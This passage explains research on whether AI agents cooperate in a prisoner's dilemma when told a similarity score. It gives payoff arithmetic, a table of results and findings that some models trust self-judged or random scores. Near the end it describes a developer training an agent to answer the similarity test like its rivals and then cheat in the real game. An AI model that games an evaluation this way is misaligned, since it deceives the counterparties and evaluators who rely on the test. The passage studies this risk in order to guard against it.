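A *similarity score* shows two agents how alike they are without revealing how either works, so it discloses much less than a program. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* found that several models cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma once the score is high enough. The exceptions matter to a company choosing an agent. GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, then fell back to zero as the score approached 100%.

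The paper also offers a theory of why similarity might support cooperation. Suppose both invoice agents plan to share, but one considers withholding. That agent assumes its partner will make the same change with probability b and otherwise share as planned. Withholding then has an expected payoff of b + 3(1 − b), or 3 − 2b, compared with 2 for sharing. Sharing is at least as good when b is 1/2 or more, the same threshold as for δ under grim trigger. This is lower than the three quarters in the earlier calculation because b is the chance that the partner would follow a change of plan, whereas the earlier figure was the chance that the two moves match. Both calculations rely on the same contested reasoning.

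Companies would need a way to measure the score. The researchers tried two methods after giving five models questions from four tests. One measured how often the models' answers agreed. In the other, each model judged its similarity to another from that model's answers and reasoning. The researchers then told the models their scores and had them play a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the invoice game. The table shows the average payoffs, where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection and 2 is the payoff for full cooperation.

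| Basis for the score | Score from measured agreement | Score from the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Expert exam questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The last row shows the danger of letting agents judge for themselves how similar they are. The models answered the exam questions so differently that they almost always defected when told how often their answers matched. When they judged similarity themselves, they considered each other much more alike and mostly cooperated.

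The models' choices also depended little on what a score measured. Some prompts attributed the score to dice rolls or coin tosses, which have no bearing on how an agent will behave. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more when such a score was higher. Only two of the five models recognised the random scores as meaningless, and both still sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. The paper warns against using similarity signals that nobody can verify.

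A dishonest developer could exploit such trust by inventing a high score and withholding every report. A more careful one could train its agent to answer the test as rival agents do but cheat in the real game. To prevent this, an independent evaluator would have to test the deployed agents, including their system prompts, in situations close to the ones they will face. It would also have to repeat the tests whenever either company changed its model or instructions.

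An agent that trusts a false score would discover the mistake after one round if it could see the other agent's moves. When those moves are hidden, it may keep sharing for months, because the score was meant to replace the evidence that would show it was false.
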